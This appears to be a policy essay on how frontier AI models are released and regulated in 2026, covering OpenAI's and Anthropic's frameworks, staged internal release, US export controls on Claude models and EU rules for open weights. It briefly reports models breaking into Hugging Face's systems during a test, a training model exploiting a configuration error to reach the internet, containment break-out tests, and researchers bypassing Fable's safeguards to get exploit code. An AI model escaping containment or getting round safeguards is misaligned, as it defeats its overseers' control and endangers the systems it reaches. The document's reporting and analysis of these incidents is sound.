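The framework made a difference here because OpenAI had defined the Critical level before it tested Astra, and it slowed down when it suspected that the model had reached it. OpenAI was less clear about how much protection would be enough. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI relied on filters and monitoring to catch the rest, but it did not name a minimum acceptable refusal rate. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the company was also rewriting the framework, most of which dates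 from 2023.

Anthropic relies less on fixed test results. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, acknowledges that the company can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has become dangerous. The policy describes dangerous abilities in words and asks for a strong argument that a model with those abilities is still safe. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The developer of such a model should be able to argue that neither access to the product nor theft of the weights would make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. An open-weight release could hardly meet this standard, because anyone could download the same weights a thief would steal.

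Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available, they need approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This extra check is sensible because every company can use the others' models to justify releasing its own.

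### From research to staff use to release

A model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it, as happened in July when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI now treats giving its own staff access to a model as a release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next.

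In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments with no live internet access. OpenAI doesn't yet know how far it can trust the model, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of these environments.

In the second stage, employees use the model for practical work. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that they can give it access to more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal systems. Isolation then offers less protection, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring for leaked data and attempts to get around restrictions. The third stage is release to outside users.

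These reviews look at the model and its safeguards together, which suits a hosted service but not an open-weight release.

The first boundary failed once, on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It deserves credit for finding the problem and acting on it, but outsiders learned the details from OpenAI two months later.

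Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have access like an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected the relationships to deepen. Even with better access, the assessors would only be advising on a decision that OpenAI makes.

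### Why a company may release too much or too little

A developer gains subscriptions, publicity and new customers from a release, while misuse of the model mostly harms people who have no connection to the developer. If hackers use a model to steal a hospital's records, the hospital may never learn which model they used, let alone recover its losses from the developer. A company that considers only its own gains and losses will therefore release some models that do more harm than good.

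Competition adds to the pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In its policy, Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. OpenAI's policy similarly allows it to adjust its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall level of risk doesn't rise, according to The Decoder.

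*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, concluded that being honest about these constraints was better than leaving promises in place that the company would not follow in practice. It also raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. A company's promise to stop alone is hard to believe when stopping could ruin the company. If it instead promises to stop only if everyone else does, it may never have to stop.

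Even developers with good intentions will release too much if each decides alone. If five companies have equally dangerous models and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its model is safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 41% (1 − 0.9^5), assuming their mistakes are independent. The most optimistic member of the group ends up deciding for everyone, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse.

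The same private incentives can lead to too little release. A company earns nothing by publishing the weights of a retired model, however useful they would be to scientists. It may also withhold a model to protect its prices and give safety as the reason. Fear of embarrassment also discourages release, because a bomb recipe that a model produced is more likely to make the news than an experiment that a researcher couldn't run.

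Outsiders can't tell from a single decision whether a company is being careful, greedy or both. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The pause costs Anthropic sales, which is some evidence of sincerity, but a company that pauses voluntarily also decides when the pause ends.

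### Publication norms and release boards

After GPT-2, some researchers wanted the field to make these judgements together. In 2021, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and research groups, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. The report advised researchers to describe the possible harms of their work, research leaders to consider those harms early in a project, and conferences to review risky papers separately. A proposal from the same year would have put a neutral board in charge of staged releases.

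In 2022, Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford University called for shared norms and suggested a review board for research access in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*. Developers would announce which models were available, and researchers would apply by describing their research plan, the kind of access they needed and how they would manage the risks. The board would then make a recommendation to the developer, who would decide.

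A board could help with the unilateralist's curse. If the five companies in the example all followed one board that was also wrong 10% of the time, the chance of a mistaken release would be 10% instead of 41%. The board could also press a company to share a model it was withholding for commercial reasons. But all five would have to accept its rulings, and the company most eager to publish has the least reason to join. Liang and colleagues' board would not have solved this problem, because it left the final decision to developers.

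The norms had more influence than the boards. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had started asking authors about the social effects of their work in 2020. The Partnership on AI followed its paper with deployment guidance in 2023, which recommended that developers of the most advanced models begin with staged rollouts and restricted access, as Anthropic and OpenAI now often do. But conference review matters less than it did, because a company can launch a model without submitting a paper. No neutral board gained the power to approve or stop releases across the industry. The closest equivalents are outside assessors, who work at the companies' invitation and on their terms.

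### A voluntary framework, then an order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models early. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models", using a classified process for testing hacking ability. Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials.

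An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval process for new models. In a staged release, the government would be the first outside the developer to get access, but only if the developer agreed.

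Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power when the Commerce Department applied national security export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The controls took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from the models. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

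According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

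A senior official gave a more critical account, telling Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. The two accounts could both be true, since a company can respond badly to a minor flaw. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the technique added little to what people could already do, and shutting down the models was disproportionate to the danger.

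The government reversed the order in steps. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable, but Anthropic knew who those users were. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this. Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

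Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also flagged ordinary users' harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for joint research.

In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law. It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. A published standard would have let the company check its safeguards before launch and let outsiders judge whether the government was treating competitors equally.

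### Officials and the customers for GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group. It had shown the model to the government before launch, and officials had asked it to start this way. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company agreed because this seemed the quickest route to a wider release. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes the group as around 20 government-approved organisations. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was taking part, and it did not publish the names.

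According to TechCentral, Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the default because it kept the best tools from companies, security teams and foreign partners.

Altman's distinction is useful. A test measures what the model can do, and its result can apply to every developer. A list of customers gives some businesses an advantage over their competitors, and officials could use it to reward friends or punish critics. But the same objection applies to a list that a company draws up, and officials may know more than OpenAI about which power stations and banks most need protection. Outsiders can check either's choices only if the names and reasons are public, and in this case the names were not.

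OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview started. Quartz (2026) reports that the Trump administration had approved the broad release. No law required that approval, and the June order expressly did not create a permit requirement. But OpenAI probably found the request it received harder to refuse because Anthropic's models were still largely offline at the time.

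### Open models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Article 53 requires developers to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and provide technical documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the model. Developers of open models don't have to provide the documentation, because much of what it would contain is already public.

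This exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model does if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
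| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing for systemic risks, reducing them and reporting serious incidents | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 once on Ai2's whole pool of 9 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, around a sixth of the limit. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so it would cross the limit after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, but Alibaba had already trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025.

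The exemption also depends on the licence. To qualify, a developer must let people use, modify and share the model freely, and must publish the weights along with information about the architecture and how to use the model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require some commercial users to sign a separate agreement. Kimi K3's licence requires this of large hosting companies, so the model would probably not qualify even if it were small.

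A limit on training compute is easy to apply but only roughly tracks danger. GLM-5.3 became much better at hacking through further training on the same base model, which may add little to the total compute. The Commission can consider other evidence, but it would first have to notice the change.

The European rules require developers to assess and reduce risks, but they don't require a regulator's permission before each release. Developers of new models have had these duties since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company keeps separate from its own release thresholds, describes how it intends to meet the European rules and a Californian transparency law.

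### American policy on Chinese open weights

American policy on Chinese models remained less settled. GZERO Media reported that in July 2026 the White House was considering adding Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions. The administration also accused Moonshot of distilling American models. Moonshot denied it, and several AI researchers doubted that it was technically plausible.

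The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may send to a listed organisation. A listing could stop a company from selling chips to Moonshot, but it is not designed to stop someone from using a file they have already downloaded. A ban on use would probably need another legal basis, although GZERO Media expected a listing to cut off American access to the laboratories' models unless the user had a licence. In late November, American businesses could still generally use Chinese open-weight models.

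The accusation of distillation is also a poor substitute for a safety test, because a model trained on stolen answers may be harmless and one trained entirely on its developer's own data may be dangerous. How the company made the model matters if the government wants to stop the theft of trade secrets, but to prevent cyberattacks, the government needs to know what the model can do.

The June executive order leaves American testing voluntary for all developers, as is participation in its framework, and it contains no separate rules for Chinese or open-weight models. CAISI, the government's testing institute, has examined the Chinese models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but the order gave it no power to make K3's developer, Moonshot, wait for the results before publishing the model's weights. American officials could warn people about K3, but they had less control over its release than over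 that of GPT-5.6.

### Weights from another country

Before publication, a government has direct power mainly over developers in its own territory. It can influence foreign developers if they want something from it, such as chips, customers or the right to do business. For example, the European Commission can threaten the Chinese developer Moonshot with a fine, but the threat matters more if Moonshot sells subscriptions in Europe than if it only posts files online. A developer can also give up the market. Meta did not license Llama 4's multimodal models to people or companies based in the EU. Law-abiding firms there would comply, but the licence could not stop a criminal from downloading the files.

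After a model's weights are published, a government can still order companies within its borders to stop hosting them or offering the model through the cloud, and it can keep the model out of public contracts. These measures can protect sensitive systems from a model the government distrusts, but they don't affect copies abroad. They also take a cheap tool away from legitimate businesses, as the technology companies warned in their July letter.

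In June, the American government could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 within hours, but it had no way to withdraw Kimi K2.7, which could produce the same demonstration. Rules that cover only domestic developers are still useful when those developers' models are well ahead, because nobody can download an equivalent from elsewhere, but they become less useful as foreign open models catch up. That is why Amodei wanted safety testing to be global, which would need China's agreement.

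Governments can make attacks less effective without that agreement. The June order required officials to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate their searches for software flaws, check what they found and decide which flaws to fix first. It also required them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate.
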